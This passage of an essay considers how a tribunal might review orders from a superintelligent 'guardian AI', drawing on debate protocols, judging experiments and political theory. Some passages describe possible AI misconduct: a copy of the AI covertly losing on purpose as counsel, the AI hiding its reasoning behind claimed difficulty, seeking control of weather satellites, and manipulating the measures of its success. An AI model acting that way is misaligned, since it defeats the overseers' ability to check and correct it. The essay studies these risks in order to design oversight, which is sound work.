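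For mathematicians this is mainly a nuisance, because they still learn that the theorem is true. It matters more to a court, which upholds or rejects a decision on the reasons given for it. If the guardian AI's written reasons differ from the argument it proved, the judges might publish a ruling based on reasons nobody has checked, and the country might rely on those reasons when it redesigns its project.

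No software can fully solve the translation problem. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no computer can do. People can still check particular translations, and a short statement about rainfall is much easier to check than a whole book. But lawyers write less precisely than mathematicians and sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose.

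Even a perfectly translated proof would only establish what happens in a mathematical model of the weather. Weather models use versions of the Navier–Stokes equations, so the guardian AI might one day prove that the monsoon fails in a particular model given particular starting measurements. The judges would still need evidence that the model behaves like the atmosphere.

The judges would also need the proof itself. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Someone might have a good reason to withhold a proof that explained how to make a weapon. The tribunal would then need its own checking program, on its own computer, so that it didn't have to accept a committee's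 word.

### Debate

Nobody can turn the whole monsoon dispute into a proof. For questions like this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two equally capable AI systems give opposite answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner, and whatever one side gains, the other loses. The three researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that telling the truth would be the best strategy.

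An invented example shows why this might work. The guardian AI claims that 1,024 rain gauges recorded a total of 700,000 millimetres last season, and an AI advocate for the country says the real total was higher. The judge has no time to add up the figures, so she tells the guardian AI to divide the gauges into two groups of 512 and give a total for each. She checks that the two totals add up to 700,000. If they do, and 700,000 is too low, at least one of them must be too low as well. The advocate points to it, and the guardian AI has to divide that group again. After ten rounds only one gauge is left, and the judge sends somebody to read it. The reading shows that the guardian AI's claim was false, and the judge has had to check only ten additions and one gauge.

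Irving, Christiano and Amodei stated the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time and memory a computer needs to answer them. They assumed a judge whose work can grow only as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Without a debate, she can check any answer that comes with a short certificate, such as the factors of 8,633, which she can multiply together. Questions with such answers form a class called NP. If both debaters play perfectly, she can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it took.

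PSPACE is almost certainly much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. It includes questions about which player can force a win in many games. If each player has ten options at every turn, a game of ten turns can go in 10 billion ways. A debate follows only one of them because each debater chooses its own best moves, so the judge looks at only ten turns.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The honest debater must be able to find the best reply, however much computing that takes. The judge must decide the last small question correctly, as she does when somebody reads the gauge. Both debaters must also want to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei knew that people might fall short of the ideal judge, and left that question to experiments.

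### When the advocate cannot find the false step

An honest debater can know that a claim is false without knowing where the mistake is. Suppose the advocate has a yearbook that gives the correct total rainfall but no figures for individual gauges, and that only one of the guardian AI's 1,024 figures is false. Each time the guardian AI divides the remaining gauges in half, the advocate has to guess which half contains the false figure. The advocate loses after a single wrong guess, because every remaining figure is then correct, and its chance of guessing right all ten times is 1 in 1,024.

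In this case, the judge could read the yearbook. But in a dispute about a forecast, the advocate's reason for doubting it may be as hard to follow as the forecast itself. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can easily produce a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, while the honest debater would need an impossible amount of computing to find the flaw.

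Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have worked on this imbalance since 2023. They first designed debates in which the honest side needs only moderate computing power and the dishonest side gains nothing from having vastly more, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). This design would be encouraging for a country whose advocate is weaker than the guardian AI, but it doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments.

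In prover-estimator debate (2025), the first AI, the prover, divides its claim into steps. The second, the estimator, judges how likely each step is to be true, which is easier than saying which step is false. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that step further to support its challenge.

In the rainfall example, the estimator could give each of the 1,024 figures a 99.9% chance of being correct. If errors were independent, the chance that all of them are correct would be only about 36%, so the guardian AI would not have established its total. To establish it, the guardian AI would have to show that the estimates are clearly too low, and it is hard to show that something is certain rather than 99.9% likely.

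But a true claim could fail in the same way if it depended on every one of a thousand steps. So the guarantee covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of the steps shift slightly. With a stable argument, an honest debater can win using about as much computing as its opponent. An argument for a forecast could be stable if it used several separate kinds of evidence, such as ocean temperatures, old eruptions and a small trial. One long chain of calculations probably would not be stable, and the guardian AI could lose even though it was right. Nobody knows how many of its correct forecasts would have a stable argument.

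### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. For example, the debaters in Khan and colleagues (2024) could quote from a text the judge was not allowed to read, and debate helped. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI judges and also tested questions with no hidden text, where debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. If the guardian AI published everything, the tribunal would face this second kind of problem, because the judges could read the file but not understand it.

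A larger recent experiment comes closer to this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from non-experts. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each question offered one true and one false statement. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Each person chose a statement, read a debate and chose again.

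Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, argued for the two statements, one each, in three turns of at most 100 words. In consultancy, the comparison procedure, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions. That statement was false in half of the sessions.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
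| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion among judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains for single judges and for the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. The voting results come from regrouping answers people had already given, so nobody has yet tested such panels directly. Discussion did not improve accuracy, since the people in that group were already 63.0% correct before they talked. This suggests that the tribunal's judges should write down their votes before they deliberate.

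These figures are only slightly better than guessing. If a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions, her disagreement with the guardian AI has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. In the earlier example with 159 appeals, judges needed a ratio of 1.65 to prevent more errors than they caused. The single judge would therefore raise total errors from 100 to about 107. The weighted vote has a ratio of about 1.9 and would lower them to about 95.

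Judges could do better by reversing decisions only when they are confident. Among participants who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, or three times for each time they were wrong. They gave only 27.6% of the judgments, so wrong decisions that judges were less confident about would stand.

In that experiment each side had an equal chance of being right, so nobody had a reason to trust one more than the other. But the tribunal would know that the guardian AI is nearly always right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this situation with 192 people and difficult questions that GPT-4 had answered with 75% accuracy. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the model. This made them more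 accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

For a guardian AI that is right 99% of the time, the balance would be worse, because so few of its decisions would be wrong. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people could check the model's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues point out that the ideal judge would not know which side the AI favours. The members of the tribunal do know, because they are hearing an appeal against its order. But they could send a separate panel a narrow question, such as whether half the spraying carries a risk above 2%, along with two unsigned arguments of equal length. The panel would not know which argument the guardian AI had written, unless the better writing revealed it.

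### Experiments with weaker AI judges

If the tribunal received thousands of appeals, it might want AI judges to sort them first. Carro and colleagues also ran their debates before eight AI models, with much less success. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from a good debate than people did.

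Panels of AI judges did not solve this. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer in 25.8% of cases, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer in only 17.7%. When the panel mixed different models, the first rate fell to 18.7% and the second rose to 25.8%, though with three judges the change may be due to chance.

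Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in most earlier experiments, neither side had to defend an answer it believed to be false.

Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models tested, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a scale that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking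 of its own once it had seen the criticism.

The judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. That kind of improvement suits a court, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a tribunal might get most of the benefit from one good written objection and the time to check it.

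Other researchers want the advocates to collaborate instead of compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which two AI advocates start with different answers and look for the "crux", the premise or step they disagree on. Either may change its answer, and a weaker AI judge reads the exchange and decides. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

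This works mostly because the advisers usually agree in the end and the judge accepts what they agree on. Jiang and colleagues prove that the judge's ability makes little difference to the result when agreement is likely. They also assume that the advisers are broadly honest. A tribunal cannot assume this about the guardian AI, and if it accepted whatever two AI systems agreed on, it would no longer be reviewing anything. But searching for a crux would still help if each side kept its own position. In the spraying case, it could show the judges early that the two forecasts differ only over whether half the spraying carries a 3% or a 1% risk.

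### From the laboratory to the courtroom

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, so they could count how often the judges found it. Nobody will know the right answer about the monsoon, at least while the ban is in force. The tribunal could only test its procedure on other questions and hope it works as well on this one.

The capability gaps in the laboratory were also modest. Claude Opus 4.5 knew much more about mirror life than the people who judged it, but they could understand each of its sentences. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied larger gaps, using four games in which a weaker AI model oversees a stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other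 three games at any given gap, but it succeeded less often in all four as the stronger model improved. The gap between a guardian AI and its human judges could be far larger than any that has been tested.

Debaters trained to win can learn to exploit their judges' mistakes, so an advocate's success before the tribunal would not prove its arguments were sound.

Value questions raise a different problem because no measurement can settle them the way a gauge can settle a debate about rainfall. In a debate about how many heat deaths a country should accept, neither side can point to the truth, so the more persuasive side may win. Advocates can still separate out the factual parts of such a question. They could establish, for example, how much more a famine death would have to count than a heat death before the ban became the better choice, and leave the weighting to the judges.

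### An advocate for the country

Debate needs somebody to argue against the guardian AI. In experiments, researchers usually run the same model on both sides, so the two sides are equally strong. The tribunal could do the same by instructing a copy of the guardian AI to act as the country's counsel, and no other advocate would be as capable.

However, a copy might not be loyal. If the guardian AI wants more power, or somebody has secretly gained control of it, the copy may have the same aims. It could lose on purpose by raising many intelligent objections but leaving out the one that would succeed, and the judges would probably admire its work. Even a loyal copy would tend to overlook the original's mistakes. The tribunal could use copies to check rainfall totals, but it should not rely on one in a case about who controls the weather satellites.

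An AI system from another developer would be more independent but probably much weaker. Its weakness may matter less than it seems, because in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues the critic had to be better than the judge, which is a low standard when the judge is human. But their critic was always as capable as the model it criticised, so the results don't show how a weaker critic would do. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A weaker advocate could probably find a misread gauge or a missing alternative, but it might miss a subtle mistake in a model of the atmosphere.

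The country should choose its own AI advocate, and the guardian AI should not be able to train it, run it or read its preparations. The advocate would need the same data as the guardian AI and the right to question it. An advocate strong enough to challenge a superintelligent system could itself be dangerous, but it would need no power beyond writing to the tribunal and its client. A single laboratory or a poor country could not pay for such an advocate, so the states would have to provide one, as many countries provide lawyers for defendants who cannot afford them.

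A loyal advocate will also argue for a client who is in the wrong. If it is very persuasive, the judges may reverse more right decisions as well as more wrong ones, and they benefit only if the extra reversals of wrong decisions outweigh the extra reversals of right ones. They could protect themselves by giving weight only to objections that they, or an expert they trust, can check. Some true objections would then fail because nobody could check them.

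An AI advocate might be most useful before an appeal begins. In the monsoon case, the country's government cannot tell whether it has been wronged, so its decision to appeal is weak evidence of an error. An advocate that understood the forecast better than the country's scientists could study it and advise the government in private. If the advocate found no fault, some governments would drop the case, though one whose people were dying of heat might still appeal. The appeals that remained would be stronger evidence of error.

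## What to order when the tribunal cannot follow the reasoning

After hearing the scientists and the AI advocates, the judges may still not understand why half the spraying would carry a 3% risk of famine. If they issue no order, the ban stays in force, which amounts to upholding it. The tribunal therefore needs a default for cases where the judges have checked what they can but cannot follow the rest of the reasoning. The default could be to uphold the guardian AI's decision, refuse it or refer it to a political body.

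### Secret reasoning and reasoning nobody can follow

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that sentencing judges could use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, even though its developer kept the method a trade secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and, in effect, barred judges from letting a score determine the sentence.

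Rost calls this problem opacity. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and people could have followed its reasoning if the developer had disclosed it. A modern AI system's reasoning can also be opaque because engineers lack the tools to read its internal workings, though better tools may solve that. Reasoning is incomprehensible, by contrast, if no human could follow it even with full access. A diligent reader can understand a difficult 200-page court judgment because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. Rost expects a superintelligent system's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since its advantage comes from steps that people cannot take.

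That expectation is probably too broad, because anyone can check some answers, such as the prime factors of a large number, no matter how the system found them. But there may be no such check for the monsoon forecast.

If the reasoning is only opaque, the judges can adjourn and order the guardian AI to disclose more. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests that tools for inspecting AI systems could eventually give people a better guarantee of legitimate decisions than they get from human agencies. If the reasoning is incomprehensible, waiting will not help. The judges may not know whether the reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible, and the guardian AI could hide its reasoning by claiming that it is too difficult for them. They could allow one adjournment for disclosure, with a deadline, and then apply the default if they still cannot follow the reasoning.

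### Why the usual checks fail together

Rost's main example is close to a guardian AI. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited task, such as monitoring threats to human survival. People can override the system and must reauthorise it from time to time. He assumes it honestly tries to do its job.

He compares it with a central bank, which publishes minutes, answers legislators' questions and has governors whom politicians can replace. If the minutes are vague, the other checks can still work, because legislators can see whether inflation is on target and can appoint somebody else.

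Rost argues that the checks on a superintelligent system fail together because they all rely on people being able to follow its reasoning. The system is answerable only if somebody can evaluate its answers. On a common liberal view, its power is legitimate only if citizens can understand the reasons for it. People can contest its decisions only if they can tell when it has acted arbitrarily.

One objection is that this argument is circular. Rost takes his tests from democratic theories that assume people can understand each other's reasons, so a system beyond human understanding was bound to fail. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, for instance, while COMPAS partly fails the legitimacy test. But people could in principle understand every institution he tested, so the mixed results don't show that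 the tests are fair to an institution people could not understand. His better reply is to state the assumption openly and ask whether each failure reveals a fault in the system or a limit of the theory. He concludes that political theory cannot yet explain how reasons nobody can follow could justify power, or how people could contest a body far more capable than themselves.

His argument also applies only to questions the judges cannot follow. They can still strike down an order that falls outside the mandate, and somebody can still read the rain gauges.

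Rost makes two design suggestions. The first is to have several AI systems check each other. This would help if no system could enforce an order without another's agreement, though today's language models often make the same mistakes. If two systems disagreed about the monsoon in terms no judge could follow, the tribunal would be no better off.

His other suggestion is to confine the system to matters whose outcomes people can judge. It could issue flood warnings, because everybody can see whether the river rose, or look for illegal viruses, because inspectors can check the freezer. But it could not ban the spraying, because nobody can observe a famine that the ban prevented. The states would lose many of the orders they wanted a superintelligent system for.

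### The case for upholding

If judges cannot follow the reasoning behind 100 orders, 99 of which are right, and have no clue which one is wrong, upholding them all produces one mistake, while refusing them all produces 99. In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule defend lenient review of human agencies, partly because an agency can have good reason to act before it can fully justify its choice.

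The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers an argument about authority as well as accuracy. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, names three conditions in Raz's account:

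- **Normal justification.** People act on the reasons they already have more reliably by following the authority than by using their own judgment.
- **Independence.** The matter is not one on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.
- **Dependence.** The authority bases its directives on reasons that apply to the people it directs.

The country already has a reason not to starve its neighbours. If it would more reliably avoid starving them by obeying the guardian AI than by trusting its own scientists, the ban meets the first condition. The country does not have to understand the forecast, just as a hiker can sensibly follow a guide whose judgment of the snow she cannot check.

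The other conditions are harder to meet. A country may be entitled to decide for itself how much heat to endure, even if it decides badly. And judges who cannot follow the guardian AI's reasoning cannot tell whether it banned the spraying because of the famine risk or for some purpose of its own.

Kirby also asks whether Raz's account needs a fourth condition, that people reliably believe the authority meets the other three. Without it, a country might have a duty to obey a system it could not distinguish from a fraud, but meeting it requires somebody who can judge the system's record. Rost reads Raz as applying his theory only where people can judge an authority's record, and doubts that they could do so for a superintelligent system. Its orders would change the world so much that people could hardly tell what would have happened otherwise. It could also foresee how they would measure its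 success and influence the results.

*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Even when people think a law is mistaken, they often obey it because they had a fair say in making it. Good results from an AI system would not give them that say. Raz acknowledged that many readers found his account implausible and that it may seem too thin.

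Upholding by default also creates a bad incentive. If the judges approve whatever they cannot follow, the guardian AI can win any appeal by being hard to follow. Even an honest system would have no reason to look for an argument that people could check.

### The case for refusing

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the law should be, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. An expert who claims power still has to answer the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer a right to rule from superior knowledge.

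Estlund developed the point in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more political power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argued that because reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, economists' expertise cannot justify enforcing their decisions on everybody, even if the economists are right. But in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he allowed that there is sometimes a good answer to the question of what makes someone boss.

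The states gave the guardian AI a mandate, so Estlund's argument does not defeat the spraying ban if the mandate covers it. But the states agreed to obey a system whose decisions judges would review. If the judges approve every order whose reasoning they cannot follow, on the grounds that the guardian AI is nearly always right, its expertise has replaced the review that was part of the agreement.

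Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* relays a reply to Estlund by the philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan argues that incompetence can be a reason to deny people power over others, not that expertise is enough to justify such power. On that view, judges who do not understand the forecast should not be the ones to lift the ban, because they would expose millions of people to a danger they cannot assess. The reply has less force when the judges are deciding whether to give the guardian AI control of the weather satellites, because refusing leaves the satellites with the people who already run them.

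The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason for refusal. As Rost summarises him, people are not free if anyone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that capacity is never used. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree, and a guardian AI that never made a mistake would still dominate people if nobody could stop it.

Pettit's argument shows that the tribunal must be able to refuse orders, but not that it should refuse every order whose reasoning it cannot follow. Judges who blocked orders without any evidence would themselves be interfering arbitrarily in the lives of the farmers those orders protect.

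Refusal can also do great harm. If 99 of 100 such orders are right, refusing them all is better only if a wrongful order does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a rightful one.

The spraying ban falls far short of passing the test. On the earlier invented figures, a wrongful ban leads to 150,000 more deaths than full spraying, while blocking a rightful ban leads to 300,000, so the wrongful ban does only half as much harm. A permanent transfer of every weather satellite could plausibly pass, because people might never be able to reverse it.

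### Making explanations costly

These figures are for a guardian AI that explains its orders equally well under either default. But if the judges refuse whatever they cannot follow, the AI has a reason to look for arguments they can check. If it found such arguments for 60 of the 100 orders, the judges would refuse 40 by default instead of 100, and could look for mistakes in the other 60.

An explanation that judges do not understand can still help them if writing it took a lot of work, as in Stephenson's model of hard-look review. His example is a workplace safety agency that wants to limit a pollutant. The judge knows only that the limit would save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. The agency knows the true number and thinks the limit is worthwhile if it saves more than 12 lives, but the judge would want at least 18.

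Since the agency issued the rule, the judge can infer that it saves between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, which is too few for her to uphold it. Suppose the agency also submits a long technical record that took as much effort to prepare as the agency would spend to save four lives. The agency would not have prepared it unless the rule saved more than 16 lives. The judge therefore raises her estimate to 18 and upholds the rule, even though she has not understood any of the record.

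This works only if the agency shares some of the judge's aims and she can roughly tell what the record cost. In another of Stephenson's examples, the agency also wants a political benefit that the judge thinks irrelevant. He calculates that an expensive record raises her estimate of the lives saved from 12.5 to 15, just enough for her to uphold the rule. His calculation treats every total of lives and political benefit as equally likely. But he also assumes that each is independently equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20, which makes middling totals more likely than extreme ones. The estimates should be about 11 and 13, so the judge would still refuse to uphold the rule. An expensive record is still evidence in the rule's favour, but weaker evidence when the agency has other motives.

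If producing a record takes no resources, the judge in the first example stays at 16 and refuses the rule. Stephenson knew that his theory would fail if explanations took trivial resources to produce, but in 2006 he could answer that agencies widely found them burdensome. He also predicted that agencies would gain no lasting advantage from getting better at writing records, because judges would come to expect more.

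Language models have since made writing easier, which can make a signal of this kind less informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Better tailoring also predicted that the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, tailoring no longer predicted success, and employers were willing to pay far less for it. In a simulation where proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

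Government agencies may be heading the same way. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, describe a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. DOGE said the plan would save 93% of the working hours, with 12 minutes for a human to review each AI-generated proposal. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) suggests that AI could also give overworked officials decisions to rubber-stamp, with the reasons already written.

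A guardian AI could produce explanations too easily for them to signal how important it considers an order. Stephenson notes that agencies can also signal in other ways, such as by using up political capital. The states could create a similar signal by allowing the guardian AI only five orders a year that the judges cannot follow. If it used one on the spraying ban, the judges would learn that it considered the ban more important than most of the other orders it could have chosen.

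A quota could prevent the guardian AI from responding to a real danger if it had already used up its orders for the year. It also would not deter a system seeking power from using an order to get the weather satellites. The judges would learn how high a priority the order was for the guardian AI, but they would still have to work out why.

### Referring the case to a political body

Instead of upholding or refusing the ban, the judges could send the case to elected politicians. The spraying country's parliament would be a poor choice, because much of the harvest at risk belongs to its neighbours. An assembly of the states that wrote the mandate would represent both sides. Referral makes sense only for decisions the mandate has not already left to the guardian AI.

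Politicians would probably not understand the forecast any better than the judges. Caputo points out that legislatures often create expert agencies because they cannot follow the subject themselves. Stephenson suspects that even the White House officials who review new regulations, and who know how to weigh costs against benefits, share some of the courts' difficulties because they have far fewer staff than the agencies. Legislators can supervise a central bank because they can see the inflation rate and have economists to advise them, but no adviser could explain the monsoon forecast. Asking the guardian AI would only give them the advice the tribunal had already heard.

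Their advantage over the judges is that they can accept a risk on behalf of the people who will bear it. Estlund objects to rule by experts because it permanently subjects some people to others, which majority rule does not. Landa and Pevnick (2019) caution that even if this argument is a good defence of direct democracy, it does not automatically extend to representative government, where a few people also decide for everyone else. An assembly of states would be even further from the voters, but many voters could still replace the governments that sent its members.

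Rost describes a European Union procedure for referring disputes to national parliaments. If they think a proposed EU law deals with something better left to the member states, they have eight weeks to object. Once objections account for a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, though it may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments reached this threshold for the first time, over a proposal on the right to collective action, including strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal but attributed this to a lack of support among the member governments. Critics noted that the parliaments had mostly argued about whether the proposal was good policy, not whether the matter should be left to the member states.

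An assembly would probably do the same, so the tribunal should send it a question that politicians are entitled to answer, such as whether the states would accept a 3% risk of famine to prevent 100,000 heat deaths. The tribunal should not ask it whether half the spraying carries that risk.

When the tribunal refers a case, it must still set a default by saying whether the ban applies while the assembly debates and what happens if the assembly cannot agree. Rost also warns that legislators who see a superintelligent system succeed may gradually give it more power, with each step taken democratically. Frequent referrals would give them many opportunities to do so.

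### Human judges cannot fully explain themselves either

Demanding a full explanation from the guardian AI may seem unfair when human judges do not give one. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that a judge's published reasons often differ from her actual reasons for the decision, even if she is honest and her reasons are good. This can happen when she knows the facts but is unsure what she ought to do.

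Suppose a judge thinks famine deaths should probably count the same as heat deaths, but sees a serious case for counting famine deaths double. She may choose an order that would be tolerable on either view. Her written judgment then defends the order as correct, and readers never learn that she was hedging.

Cox does not conclude that machines should replace judges. A machine's builders usually have to fix its aims in advance, which can prevent it from accounting for this kind of uncertainty. They may also be unsure what the aims should be.

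As she argues, no decision-maker can be expected to give a complete account of its own reasons. When a human judge has made the decision, another judge can work through the same file and reach her own conclusion, as appeal courts do every day. Nobody can do that with a forecast beyond human understanding, so the tribunal should ask the guardian AI for reasons that people can test, whether or not those reasons led it to its decision.

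### Applying the three orders to the spraying ban

Judges who cannot follow the forecast can still ask how confident they would need to be in it to uphold the ban. The table uses the earlier invented figures, counts all deaths equally and assumes that either the guardian AI or the country's scientists have the right numbers.

| Confidence in the guardian AI's forecast | Ban | Half the spraying | Full spraying | Fewest expected deaths |
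|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 124,000 | 95,000 | Full spraying |
| 50% | 200,000 | 180,000 | 275,000 | Half the spraying |
| 90% | 200,000 | 236,000 | 455,000 | Ban |

The ban is the best option if the judges are more than about 64% confident that the guardian AI is right, and full spraying is best if they are less than about 19% confident. If the guardian AI has been right on 85% of comparable rainfall questions, the judges should uphold the ban. If they have no relevant record and no idea whom to believe, half the spraying is the safest choice, but they can order it only if their mandate lets them change an order as well as cancel it.

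The tribunal could also uphold the ban for only one year, much as the Roman Republic gave its dictators emergency powers for at most six months. If the 200,000 heat deaths were spread evenly over ten years, a year's delay would lead to at most 20,000 of them. The judges could exempt a small trial from the ban and have both sides publish their forecasts beforehand. In the meantime, the assembly could decide how much famine risk the states would accept to prevent heat deaths. When the ban expired, the guardian AI would have to justify a new one with evidence that the judges could check.

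By default, the judges should refuse the guardian AI's request to control the weather satellites, because a mistaken refusal is easier to undo than a mistaken approval. They should then refer the request to the states. In an emergency, the judges could let the AI receive the satellites' data without letting it control them.

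## Testing whether the tribunal really reviews

A tribunal could formally adopt all of these defaults and still uphold every order the guardian AI issues. The judges might hold long hearings and write careful rulings without noticing that they were always going to uphold the order. The states that pay for the tribunal would want to know if this was happening, as would a country that had lost its appeal. Researchers have already measured how judges respond to advice from an algorithm.

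### Judges with a risk score

A risk score uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. In the early 2000s Virginia introduced one for sentencing people convicted of non-violent felonies, hoping to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

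One reason was that judges were consistently more lenient than recommended with young defendants, who received high risk scores because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

These departures were not necessarily mistakes, since the score predicted crime and the judges also cared about blame. Similarly, if judges lift the spraying ban because they give more weight to heat deaths than the guardian AI does, they have not made an error about the monsoon. A test of the tribunal therefore has to use questions on which a reversal can be factually wrong.

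Bail hearings come closer to that, because the judge mainly has to predict whether an arrested person will return for trial and stay out of trouble. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges who could override an algorithm's advice. Their data came from one American city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than the algorithm would have, and most of them chose no better than at random.

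The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. If one judge in ten has this ability, a tribunal of twelve has a 28% chance of including no such judge. The states could not pick these judges by reputation, so they would have to test candidates.

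All these figures depend on statistical assumptions, because nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled if released. Similarly, if a ban prevents a famine, nobody learns that the famine would have happened without it.

### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial that Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival. In even-numbered cases, they gave the judge a printout with three risk scores and an overall recommendation, which she could accept, modify or ignore. In every case she had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and she sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the arrested person's job and family.

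The printout made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. According to a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, but following them every time would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. A now-outdated language model deciding in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

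This seems to contradict the finding about the American city. But the analysis covered only one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, and that judge could easily belong to the able 10%. The two places also used different tools to produce the recommendations. *Triage Score* (2026) reports a later randomised trial of the same score in Utah, in which the researchers could see everything the judges had when they decided. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the score from that of something else in the file. The tribunal should keep an equally complete record of what its judges read.

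None of this is blanket deference. The judges overrode the machine often, usually for no gain in accuracy and sometimes at a loss.

### When people do follow the machine

Judges follow an algorithm more readily when it protects them from blame. The economist Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This would make sense if judges worry about releasing someone who then commits a crime, and feel safer when they can point to a recommendation.

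Elections also affect whether judges follow algorithmic advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

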